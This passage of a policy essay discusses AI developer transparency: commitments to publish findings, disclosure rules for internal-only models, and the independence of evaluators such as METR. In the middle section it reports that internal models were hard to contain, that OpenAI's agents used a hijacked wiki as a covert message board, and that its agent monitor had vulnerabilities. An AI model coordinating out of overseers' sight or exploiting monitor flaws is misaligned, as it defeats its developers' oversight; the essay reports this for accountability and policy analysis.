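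Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce the loss of trust without helping attackers by setting a date for publishing the details, or at least for reviewing whether to publish them. They could also use a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues suggested for government agencies. A company would publish a short code computed from its findings. The code would reveal nothing now, but would later let anyone confirm what the company had known when it published the code. The commitment would have to use cryptography that the companies' own models hadn't broken.

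### Models that only the developer uses

Without the joint statement, the public wouldn't have known that unreleased models could find such weaknesses. Open release doesn't help here, because outsiders who examine a published model learn nothing about a stronger one the company keeps for itself.

The public learns about unreleased models mostly from journalists, staff and the companies' own announcements. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal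 use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Anthropic's point is important because internal models write code and run experiments, often with access to a company's systems, and their actions can affect other people. Moody describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before disclosing it. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

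Most disclosure laws apply only when a company offers a model to others. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers for models they place on the market, and its preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks. But the summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public learns little about internal models.

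A law could require more without forcing companies to publish anything dangerous. METR's assessment suggests a practical trigger, the date when most of a company's employees get access to a model. The law could give the company a few weeks from that date to announce that the model exists, summarise its safety tests and report any serious incidents. A company might avoid the rule by giving a powerful model to only one team, so the law would probably need a second trigger based on the model's abilities or the computing power used to train it. Competitors would also learn something about the company's progress, which is the kind of information Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

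### Evaluators the developer chooses

Critics object that even an unpaid evaluator can't be fully independent if it depends on the developer for access. The developer can choose someone friendly, refuse awkward requests and decline to invite a critic back. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

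METR's record suggests that this dependence doesn't always silence an evaluator. In a May 2026 review, METR wrote that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access a few months later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a published review can't reassure readers about vetoes in general, because they would never see a review that a company had blocked.

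Better contracts would solve part of the problem. In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to its employees', and said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, so evaluators need the right to disclose that there were redactions. A contract could also stop a developer from cancelling part of an investigation that has already begun, as Anthropic cancelled the check of its computing power.

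Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would let other scientists recognise a careless or overly friendly evaluator, and would let competing companies learn from one another's safety methods. Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right goal yet, because companies' safety claims are usually too vague to verify. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, fell well short of the openness Cotra wants, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions.

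Another remedy is to have a regulator, rather than the developer, choose the evaluator or send a second team to examine the same evidence. A second team would at least show whether competent people reach the same conclusion. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report. Legislators could then judge whether the redactions were justified, although the public still couldn't.

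Giving more evaluators access to secret information creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and tried but failed to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near misses. A small non-profit that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target, and may be less able than those companies to pay for strong security.

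The most radical proposal would largely remove the need for chosen evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project under which, roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Developers would no longer control the evidence, but they would also share their methods, which Bostrom feared would intensify a race. Under the plan, the United States and China would therefore first agree to regulate advanced AI together, so that neither had to worry about the other racing ahead. Without such an agreement, a company that opened its research this far would give its methods to competitors that kept theirs secret.
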